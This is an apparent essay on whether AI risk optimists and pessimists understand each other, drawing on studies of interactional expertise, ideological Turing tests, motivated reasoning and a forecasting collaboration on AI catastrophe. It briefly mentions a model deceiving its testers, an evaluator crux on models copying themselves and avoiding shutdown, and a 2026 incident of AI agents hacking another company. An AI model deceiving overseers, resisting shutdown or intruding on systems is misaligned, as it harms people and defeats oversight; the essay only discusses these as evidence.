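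He also marked the answers himself, and on the question about going underground he thought he was right and the physicists were wrong. He had answered that the main benefit was escaping the changing gravitational pull of air moved by the wind. This had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but the physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Nobody had told him, because he no longer went to their meetings, so he was still confident in a view that was out of date.

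### Whether fluent talk is enough

Collins argues that interactional expertise lets people make sound technical judgments, in reply to the objection that he could talk like a physicist without understanding physics. Managers of large scientific projects choose between technologies that they could not build themselves, and peer reviewers assess work of a kind they have rarely done. Collins had also sat in on committees that made technical decisions about gravitational-wave research, and their members did this by talking, without doing experiments or calculations there.

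Collins's reply deals with the kind of mimicry that Noah Smith described, since a memorised paragraph would not help anyone choose between two detector designs. But something could still be missing, because Collins and Evans define understanding as something that conversation can test, which excludes anything conversation cannot reveal. Collins's own results also give only limited support to his example of peer reviewers. The best of the astronomers and astrophysicists in the 2015 test had learned about the field partly by reading papers for peer review and policy committees, yet the group's answers averaged only slightly above "unconvincing". When Collins tried to use his knowledge to work out some principles of data analysis, he got into a heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans later called the attempt "futile and, perhaps, misguided".

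Some critics think practice adds something that talk cannot supply. Collins and Evans cite Ribeiro's finding that people who are more immersed in practical work tend to understand it better. They answer that such people also hear more of the talk that goes with the work, so the finding does not separate the effect of practice from the effect of talk. The question matters for AI risk if an engineer's optimism comes partly from years of building systems and watching them fail in harmless ways. A pessimist could learn the engineer's conclusions through conversation and still find it hard to judge how much weight that experience deserves.

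Others object that the concept is too loose. In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix (2004) complain that Collins treats activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators as equal knowers. In *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, Goddiksen (2014) finds inconsistencies and needless vagueness in the definitions. Plaisance and Kennedy instead wanted to widen the concept to cover anyone who can "interact interestingly" with experts, a phrase from Collins and Evans's first definition in 2002.

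Collins and Evans respond by setting a minimum level of immersion. They say that university teaching gives people expertise in science as it is presented in classrooms, which differs from research science. They also discuss parents who became convinced that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, had caused their children's autism. These parents had a very strong reason to study the subject, and many studied it deeply. But Collins and Evans argue that because the parents had not spent time among medical researchers, they could not tell which papers those researchers took seriously.

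### Living among opponents or reading about them

The example of the MMR parents illustrates that people in a dispute can gain interactional expertise from ten years of conversation with their opponents, but not from ten years of reading what their own side writes about those opponents. The reading may teach them the subject in great detail, and it probably makes them more confident that they know what their opponents think.

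Even reading the opponents' own work may not be enough. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper that linked bursts of gamma rays to gravitational waves he claimed to have detected years before. To an outsider, the paper looked like it could win a Nobel prize. But when Collins asked gravitational-wave physicists about it, he found that none of them had read it, because they no longer trusted Weber. An outsider who only read the literature could not have known this.

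The same could easily happen with AI risk. A pessimist might spend years answering a prominent optimist whom most other optimists ignore, and an optimist might do the same with an extreme pessimist. A judge could check for this by asking entrants which well-known arguments for the conclusion they claim to hold they find embarrassing. Someone who had worked among optimists would have heard them complain about each other.

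Collins gives another example of what readers miss. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise almost far enough, and that the extra length would do the rest. In notes written for a book, Collins stopped the transcript here and invited readers who had followed the physics to work out what he should say next. He had asked whether the prototype used the system for boosting laser light that the full-sized detectors would need. It had not, and Barish conceded that the new arrangement could bring new noise, though he thought this would be a routine engineering problem. Collins warned readers who had not seen this coming that his clear explanations had made them feel they knew as much as he did. However, he had an advantage over them, because he was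 drawing on the arguments of a discontented LIGO scientist.

This may be why frequent reading did not help Brand and colleagues' imitators. It does not explain why frequent discussion with opponents did not help either, unless talking to them once a month is too little to matter.

The surveys give only indirect evidence about AI researchers. Since so few of Field's respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the optimists among them have probably not spent long talking with pessimists. A pessimist who works in machine learning is better placed to learn how the other side talks, because some of their colleagues are probably optimists. But colleagues can work together for years without discussing catastrophe. Collins became fluent in gravitational-wave physics because the physicists talked about it at lunch, and those conversations would not have taught him their views on religion.

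A pessimist who left an ordinary engineering job some years ago to work on AI safety may also be out of date, as Collins was about detectors underground. They might still expect optimists to say that AI systems are passive, even though the optimists they used to work with have had to find other arguments since the summer of 2026.

Collins and Evans suggest that anyone who claims interactional expertise should say how long they have spent talking with the group and which of its questions they could not answer. Organisers of a test on AI risk could ask entrants the same things, then check whether pessimists who had worked closely with optimists did better than those who had mainly read about them. If they did, the organisers would still have to consider whether people who choose to work among their opponents were already more willing to listen to them.

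## Whether stating the other side's case loosens fixed views

Researchers can reduce self-selection bias by randomly assigning people a side to argue, then checking whether anyone's views change. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, David Gamba, Daniel Romero and Grant Schoenebeck did this with students at a large American university.

### Students who argued against themselves

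The 203 students held views for or against proposals on subjects such as abortion, affirmative action and transgender athletes. In autumn 2023, 151 of them debated in pairs by anonymous text chat. A year later, the other 52 wrote essays instead. Each time, the researchers randomly assigned about half the students to argue against their own position. Everyone had 25 minutes to prepare and could use any source, including a language model. Students earned a bonus if most of the students judging them found them both persuasive and sincere.

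The students rated their agreement with the proposal on a five-point scale before the session, right after it, and two to six weeks later. The table shows how far they moved towards the other side on average. The last column gives the number who answered the final survey.

| Task | Right after | Weeks later | Students in final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote for the other side | 0.91 | 0.73 | 13 |
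| Debated for the other side | 0.61 | 0.50 | 46 |
| Wrote for their own side | 0.13 | −0.05 | 14 |
| Debated for their own side | 0.19 | 0.29 | 45 |

The paper reports these figures inconsistently. Its abstract gives 0.51 for the immediate change among students who debated for the other side, while its results section gives 0.61. The abstract also calls the figures standard deviations, but the methods section describes them as points on the five-point scale. If the methods section is right, 0.91 is almost one step on that scale, such as from "agree" to "neither agree nor disagree".

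Some students would have drifted towards the middle even if the task had no effect, because the study excluded neutral students and people's answers vary from day to day. The researchers counted this drift as movement towards the other side. But students who wrote for their own side hardly moved, so drift cannot explain most of the change among those who wrote for the other side.

The debate results are harder to interpret. Weeks later, students who had argued for the other side had moved only 0.22 further than those who had argued for their own, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.50. Debating itself may have shifted views somewhat, whichever side a student argued for. Both students in each pair held the same view, so those who argued for their own side heard the opposing case from someone who did not believe it. They still moved slightly, although Mill thought people had to hear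 opposing arguments from someone who believed them.

The students' feelings towards people who disagreed with them followed a different pattern. Writing for the other side made students warmer towards these people at first, but the effect had disappeared by the final survey. Debating for the other side had a smaller effect that lasted. Gamba and colleagues suggest that defending a position against live replies makes the change last longer. That is possible, but they did not randomly assign students to debate or write, and only 13 of those who wrote for the other side answered the final survey.

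None of this shows that the exercise works on people with fixed views. To take part, students had to say they were willing to discuss the subject, and the researchers describe them as at least open to changing their minds. The chat was also anonymous and had no audience, which the researchers think helped keep people from hardening their positions. Someone publicly known as an AI risk pessimist might react differently to posing as an optimist in front of colleagues.

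### Whether the best imitators changed most

Gamba and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the students who stated the other side's case most convincingly moved furthest. They had expected this pattern, which would suggest that stating a case well makes people take it more seriously. Right after the session, students whom judges found both persuasive and sincere had moved 0.28 less than the others. Weeks later, those judged sincere had moved 0.31 more, but the interval for this difference includes zero.

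However, the researchers combined students who argued for their own side with those who argued for the other, because there were too few to analyse each group separately. Many of the students who seemed sincere were arguing for their own side, so they had little reason to change their minds. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether good imitators change their minds more than bad ones.

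The researchers suspect that preparing the other side's case matters more than presenting it well. A student who spends 25 minutes looking for good arguments against abortion may be swayed by what they find, even if their essay is clumsy.

### Measuring people without changing them

If taking an ideological Turing test can change people's views, it is harder to use the test only to measure how well they understand their opponents. Suppose an organiser tests a group of AI risk pessimists, then asks how likely they think a catastrophe is and finds that they are less certain than other pessimists. Posing as optimists for an afternoon may have changed their views, or they may already have been more open-minded after years of immersion. Brand and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people what they thought of their opponents before asking them to write anything. An organiser who tested the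 same people every year would also need a comparison group that did not take the test.

The students could also look up arguments they had never seen, so a good essay might show what they had learned in the past half hour. To find out what someone has learned from ten years of arguing about AI, an organiser should give the test without warning or access to notes.

A view can also move without becoming any looser. A student who goes from "agree" to "neither agree nor disagree" may be just as unresponsive to reasons in the new position. To test whether writing the opposing case makes people more responsive, researchers could randomly assign some pessimists to write the optimists' case and others to write their own, then show both groups the same new evidence about AI. If it does, the first group should react more appropriately to the evidence, including when it supports pessimism. Gamba and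 colleagues gave their students no new evidence after the exercise, so their results show only that views moved.

### Knowing what a theory says and rejecting it

Many people know a view well but never accept it. The clearest examples in Kahan's *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* concern evolution. About 2,000 Americans took an 18-question test of scientific knowledge and reasoning. One question was whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals. Among people with average overall scores, the less religious had about an 80% chance of saying yes, and the more religious about 30%.

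Knowing more science did not close this gap. Religious people in the top 1% on the test had only about a 23% chance of saying yes. Yet most people with scores that high could work out the chance that a woman who tests positive for breast cancer has the disease, which almost nobody with an average score could do.

When the question began with the words "According to the theory of evolution", religious people answered much like non-religious people with similar scores. Kahan concludes that the original question measures cultural identity, while the reworded one measures knowledge.

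An ideological Turing test requires much more than one true-or-false answer. The reworded question was easier than one about whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and someone can know a theory's conclusion without knowing why its supporters believe it. Lawson and Worsnop's classroom research, which Kahan cites, is more relevant. The students who reasoned best were the most able to master the basics of evolutionary science, but those who initially rejected evolution were no more likely to accept it after learning the basics.

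According to other studies Kahan cites, people who say they believe in evolution are no more likely than those who reject it to answer questions about natural selection or random mutation correctly. Many believers hold a well-supported opinion on someone else's authority, as Mill described.

Kahan's rewording could be useful in a survey about AI. Researchers could ask respondents whether humans can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and then what pessimists would say. An optimist who answers yes and then gives the pessimists' reason for saying no knows the argument they are rejecting. The two answers would not show whether they had weighed it, just as Kahan's survey does not show why a religious person rejects evolution.

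### Informed people and unwelcome arguments

Knowledge may even help people resist opposing arguments. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) asked people to read arguments for and against affirmative action and gun control. Participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger and accepted them without much scrutiny, but looked for faults in the opposing ones. Reading both sides tended to make their views more extreme, especially if they were politically well informed or already had strong views.

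Well-informed people have more material for rebutting arguments they dislike. Years of rebutting the other side might also make people with entrenched views good at imitating it. Yeomans's results are a reason to doubt this, because his politically sophisticated participants were no better than others at describing the other side's arguments. They may have rebutted those arguments without remembering them accurately, or rebutted only weak versions.

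People can scrutinize opposing arguments more harshly without being biased. If someone has good grounds for a belief, an argument against it is more likely to contain a mistake than an argument for it, so it makes sense to look for the mistake. An experimenter who sees only the scrutiny cannot easily tell whether it comes from good grounds or from a wish to be right.

Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2020), in *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, raise the related objection that research on resistance has concentrated on a few heated issues and has not accounted for how much people had already thought about the reasons before the study. This matters for people immersed in the arguments about AI, because a pessimist who dismisses an objection in ten seconds may never have considered it, or may have spent a month on it five years ago.

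Kim (2025) notes in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* that recent research has found people do not always resist unwelcome information, which suggests that resistance is less general than Taber and Lodge's results might imply. In his own two survey experiments, evidence could change partisans' minds, but less so in hostile contexts. If the same is true of AI risk, an optimist who concedes nothing in an angry public exchange might still respond to the same evidence in private.

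How extreme a person's view is may matter more than which side they are on. ISSEP's *Facts Won't Save Us* describes research by Kossowska and colleagues (2025) in which people with more extreme political views, on the left or the right, resisted counterevidence more than moderates did. By analogy, people who are almost certain that AI will kill everyone and people who are almost certain that it won't may have more in common with each other than with people in between. But strong resistance, like harsher scrutiny, could come from having strong evidence for one's view.

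### Considering the opposite

If informed people use what they know to defend their views, knowing the opposing arguments is not enough, and people may also have to use those arguments to test their own beliefs. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed in *Considering the opposite* that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested this in two experiments, one on how people assess new evidence about social issues and the other on how they check their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

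This may be because considering the opposite gives people a procedure to follow, while "be fair" does not, and most people think they are being fair already. For instance, an AI risk pessimist who reads that a model deceived its testers could ask how much weight they would have given the same experiment if the model had been honest. If they would have dismissed an honest result as uninformative, they should not treat the dishonest one as decisive.

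The technique can also work on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Experts who listed reasons why the number was inappropriate were less affected by it. Doing the same could help anyone who has just heard a famous researcher's estimate of the chance of catastrophe and is about to give their own.

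An ideological Turing test does not necessarily make people do this, since an imitator can privately rebut every sentence while writing it. Some of Gamba's students evidently did more than rebut, since their views changed, but an organiser who wants this effect should ask for it directly. For example, after writing the optimists' case, a pessimist could name the part they find hardest to answer.

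*Exposure to opposing reasons reduces negative impressions of ideological opponents* (Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues, 2020) found that people assume their opponents are less likely than their allies to have good reasons. Reading reasons for the opposing position made people think less badly of those who held it. This may help explain the small link that Brand and colleagues found between passing and a kinder view of opponents.

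### Imagining a view and asking about it

Hannon's account of understanding relies on imagining how things look from another person's point of view. For *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley described some of their experiments to 336 people. About two-thirds predicted that participants told to imagine another person's point of view would judge that person more accurately.

The researchers ran 25 experiments in which participants tried to recognise emotions from faces, spot fake smiles and lies, or predict what strangers and romantic partners liked. Participants told to imagine the other person's perspective were no more accurate than those left to use their own methods. Across all the experiments, they were slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations.

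Imagining did tend to make people rely less on their own point of view, and Eyal and colleagues explain why this can look like insight. If researchers ask Democrats to predict Republicans' views only on issues where the parties are known to disagree, any Democrat who moves away from their own opinion will become more accurate, even if they have learned nothing about Republicans. To show insight, they would also have to know where the two parties agree.

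The same shortcut could help an AI risk pessimist pose as an optimist. Reversing every pessimistic belief would produce many correct answers, but it would give wrong answers on points the camps share. For example, most of Field's respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Judges could ask about a few of these shared points.

The last of the 25 experiments also tested asking the other person directly. In each of 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, one partner predicted the other's answers to 20 statements of opinion. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view, while others spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements. Those given no special instructions got 4.9 answers exactly right on average. Those who imagined their partner's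 day got 4.0, and those who asked about all 20 statements got 8.6.

Unsurprisingly, people did better after hearing the answers, even though they still had to turn what their partner had said into a number on a seven-point scale. More interestingly, participants who asked about only half the statements improved on those but not on the rest. But the researchers had chosen statements that were largely unrelated. Beliefs about AI risk are more closely connected, as Field's two clusters suggest, so an optimist's answers to some questions might help a pessimist predict the others.

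People also had little idea which method worked. Those who imagined their partner's day thought they had got 13.5 out of 20 answers right, and those who asked thought they had got 14.8. The people in the first group overestimated their scores by almost ten answers, even though they had been with their partners for ten years. A pessimist who has imagined the optimists' view for ten years could easily be as overconfident.

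In *Be Mindwise*, Epley argues that imagining the other side's perspective can drive opposing groups further apart, and that understanding comes from asking and listening. This favours the open restatement over the blind test as a way to learn, because the opponent corrects the summary. Gamba's students who argued for the other side never had to meet anyone who believed it, so they may have changed their minds in response to a view that its supporters would not have recognised.

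### Moving and standing still

People can change their minds without understanding an issue better. Gamba and colleagues assigned each student the side opposite to their own, so the exercise would have drawn supporters of an abortion law towards opposing it and opponents towards supporting it. Unless the truth lay between them, at least one group would have been moving away from it. The students had no way of knowing whether their assigned side had the better case, and the assignment did not depend on which side did. A pessimist who became more optimistic after a week of writing the optimists' case might have found a good argument, or might have been persuaded by their own fluency.

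An unchanged answer also does not prove that someone's view is fixed. Suppose three people think the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, 10% and 50%. They then learn something that all three agree is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each should triple their odds, which raises their estimates to about 3%, 25% and 75%. The first person's estimate rises by only two percentage points and the third's by 25, although both have responded correctly. On a questionnaire with five boxes, the first person would probably tick the same box as before.

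People may also hold firm because they have learned nothing new. AI forecasters from the two camps failed to converge after long discussion. Some may have been entrenched, but others may have taken most of the arguments into account years earlier. A fairer check would be to ask people in advance how much more likely a particular result would be if they were wrong than if they were right, and then wait for the result. If someone had said three times as likely, and the result occurred but their view did not change, they would have to explain why.

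## Studies of whether the two camps on AI risk understand each other

One study in which forecasters discussed AI at length without converging tested, among other things, whether the two camps understand each other. The study followed a larger forecasting tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which researchers affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with a proven skill at prediction) to estimate the main risks to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of human extinction from AI at 3%. The median superforecaster put them at 2.13% and 0.38%. The two groups worked together and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but neither persuaded the other much. They often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but still disagreed about extinction.

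In July 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested as an explanation that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was probably too little even for a smart person to absorb them. If so, the optimists needed more immersion in those arguments.

Other readers suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their outlook. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted that after so long on LessWrong he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and that he was unprepared to explain to them why he disagreed.

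### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues designed the follow-up partly to test these complaints, and describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what divides them. It brought together 11 optimists (whom the researchers call "skeptics") and 11 pessimists (the "concerned") in April and May 2023.

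The optimists were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The pessimists were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved them.

Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. The optimists had extra reading, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts from organisations such as DeepMind. The median optimist spent 80 hours on the project and the median pessimist 31.

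The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the world's population below one million or its annual economic output below $1 trillion.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
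| Pessimists | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, the most worried optimist was still less worried than the least worried pessimist. Six pessimists lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave as their reason the political response to AI, at a time when GPT-4 had just come out and governments and the public were starting to react. Only one pessimist gave a reason that sounds like something learned in a debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five optimists raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much participants would have changed their minds without the discussions.

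The result counts against Alexander's explanation, at least for these 11 optimists. They spent about two working weeks on AI alone, with pessimists available to answer their questions, and their median estimate hardly changed. However, the researchers had chosen them from people who were still below 1% after a tournament full of arguments about AI, which excluded anyone the tournament had persuaded to go higher. More time might have a larger effect on optimists who have never heard the pessimists' case.

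### Comparing two lists of arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues checked understanding mainly through a survey at the end of the project, in which they asked participants, "What do you think are the best three arguments put forward by each side?" They grouped the answers under headings, compared each group's account of its own arguments with the other group's account of them, and concluded that both groups could summarise the other side well.

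Nobody else judged the summaries. The researchers used no rating scale or pass mark, and they did not ask the optimists to grade the pessimists' account of optimism, or the reverse. The table shortens their headings.

| Whose argument | As that group put it | As the other group put it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists | Many things would have to go wrong by 2100 | Many things, often unprecedented, would have to go wrong |
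| Optimists | Killing everyone is hard | Killing everyone is hard |
| Optimists | Theory deserves little weight without real examples | The case for risk is mostly theoretical |
| Optimists | People will probably solve alignment and control | People have controlled other dangerous technologies |
| Optimists | We lack good evidence that AIs will want to harm many people | No matching heading |
| Optimists | 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous | No matching heading |
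| Pessimists | Many things would have to go right for us to survive | No matching heading |
| Pessimists | Past rates are a poor guide to transformative technology | Past rates are a poor guide to unprecedented situations |
| Pessimists | Progress is fast | Progress is fast, often faster than predicted |
| Pessimists | Instrumental convergence is likely | Instrumental convergence may be likely |
| Pessimists | Alignment is hard and unsolved | Alignment is hard |
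| Pessimists | Short-term incentives discourage caution | Incentives discourage caution |

Nine of the 12 arguments have a match. The other three are among the most important. One is about the timing of dangerous AI and another is about how likely it is to have dangerous goals, which Rosenberg and colleagues later name as two of the groups' main disagreements. The third, that survival would require many things to go right, expresses the pessimists' basic outlook.

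These gaps don't prove that anyone was unaware of the missing arguments, because each person could list only three. Some answers also came close to the missing arguments. For example, Quentin, a pessimist (the names are aliases), thought the optimists' most helpful point was that AI will take time to become part of the economy.

A match is also weak evidence of understanding. Kim, an optimist, accurately summarised one of the pessimists' arguments as "Alignment is unsolved/unsolvable", but someone who had only read a newspaper article about AI risk could have written that.

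During the video calls, participants also summarised each other's views aloud, but Rosenberg and colleagues do not report how often opponents accepted these summaries. They asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not directly whether that group understood them. Seven optimists and six pessimists were satisfied or very satisfied, while one optimist and three pessimists were dissatisfied. Some participants added that the other group misunderstood their arguments.

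Rosenberg and colleagues describe their results as "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding and the other explanations that critics had offered, but in their conclusion they call the evidence "strong". "Moderate" is more accurate. They also acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer to achieve.

### What a blind test might have caught

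Participants were not trying to pass for their opponents, so the survey cannot show whether they could have. Some of their answers suggest where they might have failed.

The optimists often credited pessimists with an argument pessimists seldom gave themselves, that we should be very cautious about extreme dangers even if they are unlikely. This is a good reason for an optimist to support safety research, but pessimists who put the chance of catastrophe at 25% don't need it. If they were judging a blind test, they might suspect that anyone who relied on it was an optimist.

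Flint, another optimist, said one reason for concern was that AIs would almost certainly reach "super-sentience" before 2100. The pessimists' own answers that Rosenberg and colleagues quote on this question don't mention sentience, and instrumental convergence doesn't require it. Flint may have meant great intelligence. A judge could have found out by asking Flint whether an AI with no feelings would be just as dangerous.

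Blake, also an optimist, imitated pessimists more closely by writing some answers in their voice. In one, which began "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding", Blake complained that the optimists had given no convincing reason to dismiss instrumental convergence. Blake had evidently learned how an irritated pessimist sounds, which a list of arguments would not reveal.

A recorded call between Blake and a pessimist called Wesley shows how people can know each other's claims and still be puzzled by them. Blake agreed that current safeguards did not look sufficient and did not know whether anyone would invent better ones in time. Wesley could not see how Blake could believe this and still put the chance of catastrophe at about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for a huge number of possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake said this might be a fair description.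 Wesley then asked why humans should end up fine in 99% of those unknown futures.

Wesley could have listed Blake's beliefs correctly in the survey but did not understand Blake in Hannon's sense, because Wesley could not see how the low estimate looked reasonable from Blake's point of view. The moderator, who belonged to neither group, gave the best restatement. During the call, both of them also learned where Wesley had got stuck.

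### Different starting assumptions

Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the remaining disagreement comes from general outlooks that have little to do with AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But the optimists thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the pessimists thought it was that people would survive alongside something much more intelligent than they are.

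Teshi, a pessimist, described the two camps' styles of reasoning as "default-success" and "default-failure". An optimist lists the events that would all have to happen for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities. A pessimist does the same with the events that would all have to happen for humanity to survive.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an optimist thinks extinction requires four steps and gives each a 20% chance, given the earlier ones. The chance of extinction is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. Suppose a pessimist thinks survival requires three things and gives each a 90% chance, given the earlier ones. The chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of extinction. These results are close to the two groups' medians, although neither person's assumptions sound extreme.

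Both calculations are valid, so at least one of the lists must be wrong. The optimist may have left out other routes to extinction, or the pessimist may have listed as necessary something we could survive without. Each could repeat the other's calculation perfectly and still not know which list is wrong.

The groups also disagreed about how far to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. The pessimists thought AI would change the world so much that past trends were of little help, so they had to reason from theory. The optimists thought such reasoning usually fails in a complicated world. Gus, one of the optimists, had followed the arguments for instrumental convergence but had discussed enough thought experiments at college to be very sceptical of them. Each group knew its own method could fail. The pessimists knew that people had often predicted upheavals from technologies that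 proved fairly unimportant, and the optimists knew that major changes sometimes happen quickly.

The two groups often didn't address each other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that pessimists who read their study may be disappointed to find few specific refutations of the case for AI risk, because the optimists kept replying that the distant future is hard to predict. A pessimist posing as an optimist might instead give the kind of detailed technical rebuttal that pessimists would find persuasive, which could be a good steelman but still sound wrong to these optimists.

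### Agreement about powerful AI

Optimists and pessimists gave similar odds that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with median estimates of 90% and 88% respectively. But many optimists thought that a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, or that people would choose not to deploy such systems widely.

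The groups also gave fairly similar chances that AI would eventually cause human extinction, halve the population, or reduce average well-being below four out of ten. The table shows each group's median estimate that at least one of these would happen in each period.

| Period | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
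| None of these by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because the figures are medians. Much of the difference is about timing. The median pessimist expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median optimist expected this in 2450. Three optimists thought it would never happen.

These answers could be turned into good questions for a blind test. A pessimist who imitated these optimists by scoffing at the idea of powerful AI would badly misrepresent their view. The same imitation might convince Field's respondents, few of whom thought existing methods could produce human-level AI or better. Gus even described a 1% risk as high. This difference between optimists is another reason to follow Somin's advice and specify which ones an entrant should imitate.

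### Whose change of mind would count

The researchers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of how likely a catastrophe was by 2100. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event in question was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

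For each group, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The pessimists would learn most from whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, said that their estimate of catastrophe had halved. If they did, the median pessimist's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median optimist's would not change. The optimists would learn most from whether the median superforecaster had raised their estimate of extinction to at least 5%. If so, the median optimist's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

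Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were not simply deferring to their friends. Participants may have reasonable grounds for being swayed by people whose reasoning they trust, because if those people change their minds, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade the participants too. Gus said the alignment researchers seemed to think very differently, so whether to follow them would depend on why they had changed their minds.

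However, the same answers could come from people whose confidence depends on their social group. Both kinds of people would change their minds when their allies did. To tell them apart, researchers could describe the new evidence without saying who found it convincing, and see whether participants still responded to it.

### An evaluator's finding as a crux

METR, which was then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question most likely to bring the groups closer was whether METR, or a project with similar aims, would conclude by the end of 2030 that, outside the laboratory, the most advanced models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off. The median optimist put the chance of such a finding at 1%, and the median pessimist at 25%.

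The forecasts of Blake and a pessimist called Yael illustrate how the researchers calculated the effect. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If an evaluator reported the three abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If no evaluator reported them, Yael's forecast would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points.

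Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's estimates into a single 22% chance of such a finding. The average gap afterwards is then

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

which is about one point less than before. On the researchers' own measure, which uses logarithms, the question removes about 5% of the disagreement. Most of this comes from pessimists becoming less worried if nothing happens.

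The optimists expected to change their estimates very little, but this doesn't mean they are entrenched. Today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates a person might hold later, so someone who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. A more useful measure is how they would respond if the unlikely event happened. The median optimist said that a finding of all three abilities would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, which is a large response to evidence, at least on paper.

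The incident in the summer of 2026, when agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company, is relevant to this crux but does not settle it, because the question requires an evaluator to conclude that models can copy themselves, gather resources and escape shutdown. James, an optimist, had objected in 2023 that models might only barely have these abilities, and that a positive finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. If an evaluator does report these abilities, pessimists may picture an AI that governments cannot turn off, while optimists may picture one that only just meets the question's wording.

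People's predictions about their own reactions may also be unreliable. The researchers asked twice how likely a later catastrophe would be if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The pessimists' median estimate was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a more carefully worded version, which was lower than their original estimate. The pessimists also often said that particular policies would not change their estimates much, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because politicians were paying more attention to AI. Stated cruxes are useful evidence of what people think their views depend on, but they can't be confirmed until the events happen and people respond to them.

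### Familiarity with safety concepts

Alexander's suggestion about the superforecasters resembles Field's explanation for scepticism among machine-learning researchers, that many of them do not know the safety literature. If Field is right, an ideological Turing test should reveal which researchers do not know it.

Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% replied. He asked, "How familiar are you with the following theoretical AI concepts?" and offered five answers, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". The concepts included the alignment problem, instrumental convergence and scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people).

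Twenty-one percent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and about another 16% knew a little about it. His abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

The table shows the correlation between familiarity with a concept and agreement with three statements. A correlation of −1 would mean that the people who knew most about a concept always agreed least, and zero would mean no linear relationship.

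| Concept | Catastrophic risks are overstated | We can always turn off AIs that misbehave | Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Scalable oversight | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| Instrumental convergence | −0.23 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

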